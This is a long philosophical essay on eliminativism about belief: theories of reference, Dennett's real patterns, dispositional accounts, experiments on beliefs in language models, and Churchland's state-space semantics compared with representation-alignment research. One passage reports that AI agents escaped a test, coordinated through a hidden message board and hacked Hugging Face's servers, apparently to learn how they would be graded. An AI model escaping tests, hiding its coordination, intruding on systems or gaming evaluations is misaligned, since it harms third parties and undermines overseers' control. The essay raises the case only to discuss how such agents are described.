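Eliminativists use the principle to get from "the word 'belief' refers to nothing" to "there are no beliefs", and Lycan can use it to get from "the word refers to an information-bearing state" to "there are beliefs". Bishop and Stich accept the principle, and think that a relation can be reference only if it makes the principle true. But the description theory and the causal-historical theory connect words with different things, so at most one can meet this condition. Neither side had argued that its theory meets it.

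A *deflationary* theory of reference meets the condition automatically, because it consists only of principles of this form. But it doesn't help here, because under such a theory the only way to find out whether "belief" refers to anything is to find out whether there are beliefs.

Cohnitz replied that nothing is wrong in principle with arguing from reference to existence. A theory of reference could earn support from words that nobody disputes, and philosophers could then apply it to "belief". Michael Bishop objected that the method would then be useful only for a few hard cases, and Cohnitz answered that those may be the cases philosophers care about. Cohnitz is right that such an argument can be valid. But easy cases such as "Queen Elizabeth I" give little reason to choose between a description theory and a causal theory, since both can get them right. The choice matters for "belief" only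 if folk psychology is badly wrong, and Stich found little agreement about what words refer to when the theory behind them is badly wrong.

In *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, Jackson (2009) answered Stich's challenge by arguing that the relations that matter for existence are the ones needed to capture what people assert, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Stich and His Critics*. Stich replied that eliminativists could put their argument in terms of thoughts instead of assertions. The reviewer adds that someone would then have to say which relation between thoughts and the world matters. Devitt, like Stich, distrusted approaching the question through language, and he recommended asking directly what exists.

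### A choice about a word

In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich held that even if science develops just as eliminativists expect, no argument from those developments shows that beliefs do not exist. He thought social and political considerations help settle such questions. Papineau notes that Stich had already written in 1993 that political manoeuvring among scientists often determines how they go on using a term.

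Papineau reaches a similar conclusion while keeping a description theory. He divides what people accept about a kind of thing into claims that definitely help to define the word, claims that definitely do not, and claims whose status is unsettled. For instance, the definition of "atom" definitely includes being the smallest part of matter that chemists can separate, but whether it also includes having a nucleus may be unsettled. Normally this doesn't matter, because the same things fit the definition either way. It matters if we discover something that fits the definite claims but not the unsettled ones. Suppose some brain states fit every claim that definitely defines "belief" but are not separate causes, and it was never settled whether beliefs have to be. Then there is no fact about whether these states are beliefs until people decide how to use the word.

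Papineau doubts that anything makes one decision right. He compares caloric with electricity, which scientists also once described as a fluid. They gave up both fluids but kept the word "electricity" and dropped "caloric". He suspects that the difference had more to do with whether they wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with it.

The two cases are less alike than he suggests. Charge is conserved, as the electric fluid was supposed to be, and electrons really do flow through a metal wire. Caloric was also supposed to be conserved, but heat is not, since rubbing two objects together keeps producing more of it. More of the old description was true of electricity than of heat, which gave scientists a reason to keep the word "electricity".

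Another reason to keep a word is that the category it names is useful. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich says he was wrong in 1983 to expect all serious psychology to turn into computational theories. Psychologists who study biased judgment, or how children come to understand minds, have instead done well while apparently talking about ordinary beliefs and desires. He adds that their notion of content may turn out to differ from the everyday one. Some philosophers have since proposed deliberately revising the concept of belief.

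### What remains a matter of fact

How closely an inner state matches the folk description does not depend on anyone's choice of words. In *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World* (2004), Stich discusses Kim Sterelny's view that folk psychology gets some important features of the mind right, but fewer than its defenders suppose. Stich wonders whether Sterelny means that the folk have made a serious mistake, but not a catastrophic one like believing in phlogiston. Traces would show a worse mistake than that, while a brain whose states fitted every platitude except that they can be lost one at a time would show a milder one.

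Counting platitudes is a crude measure, because some matter more than others. If Henry could never forget where his keys were without also forgetting something else, ordinary explanations of what people do would hardly change. If there were never a fact about which of two reasons a person acted on, many of those explanations would overstate the facts. How much weight to give each failure depends partly on what people want the word "belief" for, but whether a state fails in a given way does not. If one researcher thinks a network used the fact about the train to conclude that the butler was lying, and another thinks there is no answer to which fact it used, they disagree about the network, whatever either means by "belief".

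## From 1991: accounts of belief on which the architecture does not matter

Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument depends on the premise that folk psychology includes claims about how memory is organised inside the head. Many philosophers reject that premise, and Dennett often seemed to. Stich saw that if Dennett is right about what beliefs are, no discovery about inner mechanisms could show that a creature has no beliefs, as long as it behaves in the right way. Other accounts also don't require any particular inner mechanism, but they still treat beliefs as causes. These accounts differ on whether Inspector Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

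### Bar codes and gliders

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real, rather than merely read into the data by an observer, if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of them. This holds whether or not anyone has found that description.

Dennett illustrated this with pictures of alternating black and white blocks, like a bar code, in which a computer had flipped some of the dots at random. Suppose such a picture has 900 dots. Recording whether each dot is black or white takes 900 bits. A shorter description would be "a bar code, except for the following dots". Listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits if 1 dot in 100 is wrong, about 420 if 1 in 10 is wrong, and about 730 if 1 in 4 is wrong. If half the dots are wrong, the list takes all 900 bits, so nothing is left of the pattern. An observer who accepts some errors can leave out the list and say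 "a bar code". Dennett thought that people do something similar when they use beliefs and desires to predict one another, accepting some mistakes in return for very quick predictions.

His other main example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway and played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours. If exactly three of them are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it is off. The rules refer only to cells and their neighbours, but one arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Using the rules to predict where a glider will be after 40 steps on a grid of 10,000 cells requires calculating 400,000 cell states. Someone who knows about gliders can immediately predict that it will be ten cells further along the diagonal,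 provided it does not hit anything.

Players can also build a working computer out of such arrangements, which could in principle play chess. The easiest way to predict the grid's next moves would then be to work out a good chess move. Anyone predicting it this way would be treating the arrangement as if it knew where the pieces were and wanted to win.

For Dennett, beliefs are real in the way that gliders are. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his position, explains that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well a given observer can model its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett accepted that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to the same person and model that person's behaviour equally well, each making different mistakes. He thought there was then no deeper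 fact about which of them was right.

Beliefs of this kind can exist even if the network's storage is distributed. Similarly, people accept that gliders exist in Conway's Game of Life, even though a glider has no lasting parts and moves as some cells turn on and others turn off.

### Dispositions and in-between cases

Gilbert Ryle had proposed a related account in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He thought that believing the ice is thin consists in being inclined to say so, skate carefully, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. He denied that the belief is a further thing inside the skater that produces these tendencies. Critics objected that the tendencies depend on what else the skater believes and wants. For example, a skater who hoped that a rival would fall in would not warn him.

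Eric Schwitzgebel revived the approach in 2002. In his version, each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. The stereotype for believing that the ice is thin includes dispositions to feel and think certain things as well as to act in certain ways, so a skater who maliciously doesn't warn others can still fit it by feeling nervous on the ice. A person has a belief if they match its stereotype closely enough, not counting departures that their circumstances explain.

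Many people only partly match the stereotype for a belief. A woman might sincerely say, and argue well, that opening an umbrella indoors does not bring bad luck, yet never open one indoors herself and feel uneasy when others do. On Schwitzgebel's account, there is no fact about whether she *really* believes this beyond what she tends to say, do and feel. Her case, like gradual forgetting, is harder to explain if beliefs are stored sentences, because a sentence is either in the store or not.

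The account also gives a sensible result for Network A, and we can apply it to neural networks without looking at their weights. Network A classifies "Dogs have fur" as true, but it cannot look for a dog's fur or be surprised by a bald dog, so it matches only a small part of the stereotype. A large language model matches much more, because it can assert that dogs have fur, draw conclusions from it and use it in planning a visit to a groomer. It is much harder to say whether the model has any of the relevant feelings.

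### Egan and Bogdan on what ordinary people assume

Dennett and Ryle avoid the eliminativist argument by denying that a belief is a separate inner cause. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks this misdescribes ordinary practice. When people say a woman quit smoking because she believed it was harming her health, they seem to use "because" just as they do when they say a fire started because the wiring was overloaded. Egan agrees with Ramsey and colleagues that people treat beliefs as inner causes with contents, but she denies that people assume anything about what those causes are made of or how they are arranged. She calls this position *minimalism*.

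Her best evidence is that children can attribute beliefs and desires competently by about age six, and nothing suggests that they have views about how the brain stores information. Adults also largely agree about who believes what, although they disagree about what a belief is or have no idea. For everyday purposes, it makes no difference whether beliefs are brain structures or states of a soul.

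Ramsey and colleagues infer that, because no separate part of a network represents a given proposition, the network's representation of that proposition causes nothing. Egan then objects that this follows only if a cause has to be a separate part. As a counterexample, she suggests that the gene for sickle cell anaemia causes the disease even though the structure that makes up the gene probably has no special place in biochemistry. The example is poor, because by 1995 biochemists had long since traced the disease to a change in a single building block of haemoglobin. A traffic jam would have been a better example, because it can make a driver late even though traffic jams don't appear in any law about engines or brakes.

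This shows that something spread out can be a cause, but not that two beliefs stored in exactly the same weights can be *different* causes, which Clouseau's case requires. Two traffic jams, by contrast, are usually in different places. In the small butler network with no hidden units, contributions to shared weights could be told apart because of the network's architecture, but other networks might not allow this.

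Egan also considers an argument from Martin Davies. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and then infers the same about Elmer, relies both times on understanding what a bachelor is. Davies concluded that common sense requires a single inner state to be at work in both inferences. Distributed networks may have no such state. For example, Smolensky had said that a network's patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar are similar but not identical. Egan replies that ordinary people have no opinion about how understanding a word works inside the head, and that Davies took the requirement from the theory that thinking is computation over symbols.

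Minimalism still allows folk psychology to be false. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. We could predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs to it, but the robot's own beliefs would not be causing that behaviour. If most people were like this, folk psychology would be wrong about them. Dennett's account has more difficulty distinguishing the robot from a believer, because the same pattern is present in the behaviour of both.

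In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan argues that eliminativists face a dilemma. If folk psychology requires only that something in the head makes beliefs possible, connectionism does not conflict with it. If it requires symbols with a particular structure, connectionism may conflict with it, but then eliminativists have misdescribed folk psychology. Introspection does not help them either, since Bogdan finds his own spontaneous thinking so loose and disorderly that it would favour connectionism if it were evidence of architecture at all.

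The way people attribute mental states does not reveal the underlying mechanisms either. One can say that a woman saw the boat, or that she saw that the boat was approaching, but nobody concludes from this that people have one visual system for objects and another for facts. Bogdan suggests that folk psychology may work so well because it involves no assumptions about mechanisms. "David thinks the sand is hot" can be true whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee.

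He goes further than Egan, suggesting that everyday talk of beliefs may not be meant to describe the actual causal processes in anyone's head. This makes folk psychology even safer from eliminativism, but it gives up a distinction people seem to care about, between the reason someone acted on and a reason they merely had.

### Which belief did Clouseau use?

Andy Clark tried to keep that distinction without requiring separate inner parts, in a proposal he called "dog-legged realism". The first step is to establish that a creature has beliefs at all. According to Stich, Clark required it to grasp the concepts in the beliefs people attribute to it and to have a conscious mental life. The second step is to pick out the beliefs that caused an action by asking what would have happened without them. For example, a man who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief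 that there had been a crash, but he would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur.

Stich objected that this test fails for Clouseau, who has a spare reason for the same conclusion.

Someone who thinks of beliefs as dispositions can reply by asking what else Clouseau would do. Suppose he learns that the morning train is running after all. If he had relied on his belief about the train, he will probably hesitate until he remembers the hotel, but if he had relied on his belief about the hotel, he will not hesitate. If asked to prove his case, he is likely to cite first the evidence he used. Together, such tendencies would often show which belief he had relied on.

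They are not infallible, though. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality. Clouseau might similarly cite the timetable because trains are easier to explain to a jury, even though his belief about the hotel had convinced him.

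Suppose that two versions of Clouseau have the same dispositions from now on, but only one used the train belief. An account on which beliefs are patterns or dispositions cannot allow for this difference unless it counts the events in Clouseau's head at the time as part of the pattern. Dennett could accept that in such a case there is no fact about which belief Clouseau used. That seems a small loss if such cases are rare, but he would be rejecting the principle about Clouseau rather than showing that a distributed network can satisfy it. Egan wants to keep the principle, so she needs some fact about what happened inside Clouseau.

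### One number behind sixteen answers

Researchers can try out Dennett's test for a real pattern. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder did something close to this when they asked whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict how a language model would answer many different questions about the same case.

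They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile but is not told whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it reads about a social science experiment and must judge which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

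For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 responses. Three were judgments of likelihood: a probability, a choice among five ranges of probability, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were choices between two options. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 came in matched sets of three. For example, the model might be told to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent, or that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or that a bet on the disease wins 4 points or loses 1. Someone who maximises expected value would switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three.

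Let *z* be the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. The main equation for decisions can be written in terms of odds:

odds of saying yes = (odds given by *z* ÷ odds at the threshold)^β

The threshold is the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely. β, which must be positive, measures how sharply the model switches between them. Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and β is 2. If *z* is one third, the odds are 1 to 2, which is twice the threshold odds. The odds of a yes are 2², or 4 to 1, so the probability of a yes is 80 per cent. If *z* is one ninth, the probability is 20 per cent.

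This restriction is essential because a real number can have endlessly many digits, so an unrestricted formula could encode any set of 16 answers in a single number.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas for nine models on some of the cases and tested them on others. In the test cases they estimated *z* from the three likelihood judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. Concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models; guessing would score 0.5. R², roughly the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for, was about 60 to 90 per cent for these models. Less capable models scored much lower on both measures.

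The predictions also carried over to new situations. The researchers fitted a shared formula to two of the matched ways of posing a decision, in two of the domains, and used it to predict responses to the remaining way in the remaining domain. The most capable models stayed highly predictable, but predictions for the weaker ones became noticeably worse. Wording also affected weaker models more, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Using two numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, did not detectably improve the results.

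This is good evidence of a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because one number for each case and a formula that all the cases share give much of the information in 16 separate answers. The poor results for weaker models matter just as much, because they bear on Churchland's comparison of functionalists to an alchemist who protects his spirits from every discovery about atoms. The claim that a system has beliefs of Dennett's kind can fail, and it came much closer to failing for some of these models.

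The result is weaker evidence for belief in any richer sense. A hospital's risk calculator that calculated a probability and compared it with a threshold would fit the formula perfectly, but few people would say it believed anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs by the mechanisms people use. They studied only one-off decisions, and leave to later work the question of whether beliefs predict behaviour as well in other tasks.

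The cases also test judgments that a model makes about something it has just read, rather than standing beliefs such as that Paris is the capital of France. Even those judgments depend partly on the conversation and not only on the model. In a further experiment, the researchers had each of two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So the same model can form different beliefs about the same patient in different conversations.

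The method also cannot show which beliefs led Clouseau to conclude that the butler is lying. Its *z* would measure his confidence in that conclusion, which could be 0.95 whether he inferred it from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

### The dispute over describing AI agents

A sceptic can accept that we can predict a model's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, and still argue that something else explains that behaviour. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Alex Grzankowski and colleagues examine two common arguments of this kind.

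One objection is that a model that solves a problem but fails on a slightly altered version may never have had the ability it seemed to have. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive words as chunks rather than letters. People also make strange mistakes, as when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf had similarly distinguished a model's underlying competence from its performance on a particular test. They also warned against assuming that a model's method cannot be general just because it differs from the human one.

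There are two replies to the other argument, that a model only predicts the next word. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a logical task. And "it predicts the next word" is compatible with any output, so it doesn't help forecast which one will appear. These replies seem right, but they only remove objections. The undemanding account of belief that Grzankowski and colleagues offer comes from Fodor, and it still requires the kind of inner state that Ramsey and colleagues could not find in Network A, so the architecture matters on this account too.

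The dispute became more heated in 2026. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) recounts that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test, coordinated through a hidden message board and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as forming civilisations and speculated about the frustration they felt. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticised these remarks for humanising the agents. Fortune (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that phrases such as "going rogue" make AI harder to control.

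Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, used Dennett's own distinctions to object. Dennett contrasted the *intentional stance*, in which we predict what a system will do from its beliefs and desires, with the *design stance*, in which we predict it from what its makers built it to do. Salvaggio often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but he objects to treating this as the only question worth asking, because that draws attention away from the companies' decisions. He also rejects relying on the design stance alone, since a program that runs code acts on the world whether or not it intends anything.

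Goedecke answers the worry about responsibility by arguing that if overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, people would blame OpenAI without first having to deny that interns have minds. That is correct, and it shows that blame is largely a separate question from belief. Human-like wording may still mislead. Brookings argues that the phrase "AI makes a decision" can hide the people who chose to act on a model's output. This is a reason to choose words carefully, but it is not evidence about what the agents believed.

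Other critics deny that the agents have the right kind of purposes. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that present AI agents act for purposes that people have imposed on them, while living things have their own. Shea's claim is compatible with Egan's account of belief. Her remote-controlled robot doesn't count as having beliefs because someone else is moving its limbs, but an agent that works out for itself how to reach an imposed goal might still be acting on its own beliefs. Costa (2026), in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, sees the main danger as incoherent models combined with people who project human qualities onto them. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that incoherence is becoming a weaker objection, at least for simple decisions.

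Prediction offers a better test than arguments about vocabulary. According to Salvaggio, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon believes that the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of a strategy to understand how they would be graded. If he is right, similar agents should mostly ignore servers that hold nothing about grading. Someone who knew only the design of the test, which Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* describes as 898 hacking puzzles, might instead expect the agents to attack whatever they could reach. On Dennett's view, attributing a goal to the agents is justified if it predicts their choices better than the design does, and the same condition applies to attributing frustration.

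### Why the mechanism still matters

Ryle's approach lost favour partly because, as Noema's *Why AI Doesn’t Need A ‘Mind’ To Matter* explains, the same behaviour can come from different inner mechanisms. Two language models could give the same 16 answers about every patient in different ways. One might work out a probability and use it for all its decisions. The other might have a separate habit for each kind of question, and training might happen to have made those habits consistent. Smolin and Wilder's formula would fit both models equally well.

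The difference would appear if developers trained both models to report a lower risk for patients who exercise. The model that works from a single probability could change its decisions and bets too, while the other might change only the risk it reports. Its responses would then no longer fit the pattern that had justified attributing a belief to it. Dennett could count these later responses as part of the pattern, but nobody could have predicted them from the original answers, which were the same for both models.

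On accounts of this kind, Ramsey and colleagues' findings don't threaten beliefs, because whether a system has beliefs depends little or not at all on its internal mechanism. But these accounts also leave out most of what the mechanism could explain, including why a system's answers fit together and what would have to change inside Henry for him to forget where he left his keys.

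## From 1986: positions in activation space as a replacement for propositions

Eliminativists who find no beliefs in a neural network still have to say what is there instead. Paul Churchland had only sketches of an answer in 1981. From about 1986, according to the Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), he worked mainly with artificial neural networks, and he used them to develop a theory called *state-space semantics*. On this theory, a concept is a region in the space of activation patterns a network can produce, and two concepts are similar in meaning if their regions are close together.

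### Mines and rocks

One of Churchland's examples was a network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained in 1988 to tell mines from rocks by sonar. Its input was 60 numbers giving the strength of an echo in different frequency bands, and its two outputs stood for "mine" and "rock". A version with 12 hidden units correctly classified about 90 per cent of echoes that were not in its training data.

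Each echo produces 12 activation values in the hidden units, and these define a point in a 12-dimensional space. Before training, the points for mines and rocks are mixed together. Training adjusts the weights, which changes the activation values and so moves the points. By the end, the points for mines mostly lie in one region and those for rocks in another. Near the centre of each region is the activation pattern for a typical mine or rock, which Churchland calls a *prototype*. The network classifies a new echo as a mine if its point is close enough to the mine prototype.

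The theory therefore offers replacements for both occurrent and dispositional belief. Occurrent belief is replaced by a point in the space, which exists only while the network is processing an echo. The division of the space into regions replaces dispositional belief. It lasts as long as the weights do, and Churchland thinks it is what learning produces.

In *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?*, Churchland compares a concept to a point on a road map. A dot stands for a particular town because of its distances from all the other dots and lines, not because of anything about the ink or its grid reference. The printer could have turned the whole road system by 45 degrees, and the dot would still stand for the same town. Churchland thinks that concepts likewise get their meaning from their distances to other concepts. This also gives him a substitute for false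 belief. A network makes a mistake when the cause of an activation pattern is not the kind of thing that the map as a whole assigns to that point, as when an echo from a rock produces a pattern in the mine region.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (1999) sets out the argument for eliminativism that Churchland built on this. If the brain works by turning one pattern of activation into another, those patterns differ from propositions at least as much as oxygen differs from phlogiston. Churchland concludes that science should drop propositional attitudes, as chemists dropped phlogiston.

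Churchland's comparison proves less than he wanted. He allowed that a network might have a region of activation space for the situation in which a mouse is eating sesame seeds. Clark replies that a creature with such a region, and with behaviour as complex as ours, would be an excellent candidate for believing that a mouse is eating sesame seeds. John Bickle expects folk psychology to be revised rather than eliminated. He thinks it is roughly right about what many mental states do and what they are about, but wrong in describing their contents as sentences.

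### What the axes stand for

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness in a space means nothing until someone says what the axes stand for. Churchland had illustrated his theory with a space of faces, in which one axis was the width of the nose. Fodor and Lepore (1999) point out in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that if that axis stood for the weight of the face's owner instead, neighbouring points would no longer be faces that look alike. But saying that an axis stands for nose width uses the ordinary notion of content, which the theory was supposed to explain. Giving nose width a position in another space would not help, because the axes of that space would also need to be interpreted.

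If the axes are just the hidden units, with no meanings attached, a network with 12 hidden units and one with 24 do not share an activation space. Nothing then determines whether a point in one means the same as a point in the other. Two people's brains presumably differ in the same way.

An axis might get its meaning from its causes. In 1981 the Churchlands had described *calibrational* content, which a state has if it reliably indicates something, as a certain height of alcohol in a thermometer indicates 0°C. Fodor and Lepore don't object to causal theories of content, but they ask why Churchland would apply one only to the axes. If an axis can mean red because red things affect it, a state can mean dog because dogs cause it, and its position in a space isn't needed to explain its meaning.

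They add that people's spaces differ because their beliefs do. One person might think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska then has a position on an axis that the second person's space lacks, and the theory provides no rule for how much this matters.

### Comparing distances

Churchland published his answer in 1998, relying on experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, whose longer account appeared in 2000. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Laakso and Cottrell propose that, regardless of the axes, two networks represent things in the same way to the extent that the distances between points in one match the distances between the corresponding points in the other.

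To apply the test, one shows both networks the same *m* items and records their hidden activations. For each network, one then computes the distance between the activations for every pair of items, which gives a list of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances. The networks' similarity is the correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the distances rise and fall exactly together.

Suppose that one network has two hidden units, another has three, and both have patterns for rain, snow and sunshine:

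two units: rain (0, 0), snow (3, 0), sunshine (0, 4)

three units: rain (0, 0, 0), snow (0, 0, 6), sunshine (4.8, 6.4, 0)

No unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other. The distances for rain–snow, rain–sunshine and snow–sunshine are 3, 4 and 5 in the smaller network, and 6, 8 and 10 in the larger one. The second list is double the first, so the correlation is 1. If the larger network's rain and snow patterns were swapped, its distances would be 6, 10 and 8, and the correlation would drop to 0.5.

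Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four different codes, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Networks trained on the same code always had correlations above 0.87, even though they started from different random weights. For three of the codes, correlations between networks trained on different codes were still above 0.8. In a second experiment they varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, but networks with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with others trained on the same code. Their correlation with the input was only about 0.2 to 0.3, so they were not simply copying it.

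These results refute the claim that networks of different sizes cannot be compared. They are weaker evidence that networks develop shared concepts on their own, because the researchers trained every network to give the same five answers. Training a network to answer "red" to 115 samples strongly favors similar activation patterns for those samples. Agreement was also limited in the second experiment, where networks trained on two very different codes had a correlation of only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this mostly to shorter training.

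Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts. They replied that Churchland had instead tried to explain how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, and that he had not succeeded even at that. In one of their examples, two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on the axes they share, but it would be odd to conclude that the concepts are much the same.

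The example does not hurt the distance measure as much as they suppose. If someone thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles, their pattern for rocks should lie unusually close to their patterns for animals, and the distances would show this. The measure still does not determine how much difference is too much. That is a real gap if psychology needs people to have exactly the same concepts, but many everyday comparisons of what people think don't require that.

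### Matching shapes without labels

Evan Tiffany pointed out a further weakness in Laakso and Cottrell's method. Comparing distances requires knowing which point in one network corresponds to which point in the other, and Laakso and Cottrell paired the points that the same colour sample had caused. A theory that was supposed to explain meaning by internal geometry therefore relied on outside causes.

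Churchland (2007), in *Neurosemantics*, accepts the complaint and tries to do without the labels. He imagines two networks that have each learned to recognise the faces of four families. Each network has four prototypes, which form the corners of an irregular solid. Churchland lays the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other and turns one of them until all the corners meet. If the solids have the same shape and no symmetry, they fit together in only one way, and this pairs the prototypes without anyone having to know whose faces caused them.

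Because Churchland's method compares only geometry, it can pair the wrong concepts. If the rain and snow patterns in the larger weather network are exchanged, its triangle still has sides of 6, 8 and 10. The method then finds a perfect fit, but it pairs the pattern that rain causes in one network with the pattern that snow causes in the other. Churchland could say that the larger network always mistakes snow for rain, but that is hard to accept if the network also predicts that snow will settle on roofs and that children will build snowmen. A network that predicted those things would have patterns for roofs and children too, however, and the larger shapes would no longer match with rain and snow exchanged. Whether geometry alone can pair concepts correctly therefore depends on how many concepts there are and how irregular their arrangement is. Churchland had four invented points, and nobody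 could test the idea on thousands of real ones until networks had learned from large amounts of text.

### From word vectors to translation without pairs

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google trained small networks to predict words from their neighbours, which gave each word a vector. Words with similar uses had nearby vectors, and some differences between words had a consistent direction. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point whose nearest word was "queen", if the program excluded the three input words. The same year, Mikolov and two colleagues found that a single linear map, a combination of rotating and stretching, could take many English word vectors close to the vectors of their Spanish translations. They needed a dictionary of several thousand word pairs to find the map, so this was a version of Churchland's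 idea that still relied on word labels.

Neuroscientists had meanwhile begun to compare brains by the distances between patterns of activity. Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini, who cite Laakso and Cottrell among their forerunners, compared the patterns that the same pictures produced in the visual cortex of monkeys and people, and found that the patterns were arranged similarly in both. This matters to an eliminativist, who needs a theory that applies to brains as well as to artificial networks.

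Minyoung Huh and colleagues generalised from such findings in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's nearest neighbours were the same in both models' representations. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the highest score was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and Huh and colleagues said they did not know whether this was strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

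Rishi Jha and colleagues came much closer to Churchland's test in 2025. They worked with *embedding models*, which turn a passage of text into a single vector, and trained a program, vec2vec, to translate one model's vectors into another's. They gave it vectors from both models, but no matched pairs and no information about the source texts. The program had to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from the other model's real ones, recover the original vector after translating it there and back, and preserve the distances between vectors. For some pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction. In the best cases, the program matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without an error.

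That is a good answer to the objection that nothing determines when points in two networks mean the same. The shape of the two sets of points was enough to determine this, without anyone interpreting an axis. However, the models had all learned from text that people wrote, much of it presumably the same text. The result shows that shared experience can produce a recognisable shape in very different networks, but a creature with a different life might not end up with that shape.

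In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić challenged the broader hypothesis. They found that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when there is no similarity to detect, and they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled items. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall shape between vision and language models disappeared, though some of the same items were still neighbours in both. Two maps could likewise show the same towns next to each other but different distances from one coast to the other. Churchland's theory requires more similarity than this, because he holds that a concept gets its meaning from its distances to everything else.

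Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that even when the distances match, comparing them can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how two systems work. Suppose one network recognises animals by their outlines and another by the background. If every polar bear in the test pictures is on ice and every camel is on sand, the two networks could produce very similar distances, although only the first has learned anything about the animals.

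### Negation, roles and wanting

Even a shared and stable geometry would replace propositions only if it could do what propositions do in explanations of behaviour. The example of the woman with the umbrella gives three tests of whether it could.

She has to distinguish "it will rain" from "it will not rain". The two sentences have the same subject and almost the same words, so embedding models often put them close together, although they cannot both be true. Word vectors had the same problem with "hot" and "cold". A network could keep the two thoughts apart, for example by moving a point in a fixed direction whenever a sentence is negated, but then the direction of the movement, rather than closeness, would express negation. Prototypes don't help either, because the situations in which it doesn't rain include snow, fog and blazing sun, and they have no typical case for a region to centre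 on.

She also has to distinguish who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues found role vectors in language models, which show that geometry can express this distinction. Fodor and Lepore would say that similarity plays no part in it, because a word must contribute the same thing to every sentence it appears in, and similarity does not carry over from parts to wholes. In their example, cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are nothing like explosions.

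Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, draws a related contrast between symbolic systems and neural networks. A symbolic system can infer P from "P and Q" whatever P and Q are, because the operation depends only on the form. Veres argues that a network makes the inference only because training has associated the two patterns, and so would fail with unfamiliar sentences. That prediction now looks too pessimistic, as current language models routinely make such inferences about sentences absent from their training data. But their success does not favour Churchland, because the more a network's behaviour depends on reusable parts in definite roles, the more its vectors resemble propositions in another notation.

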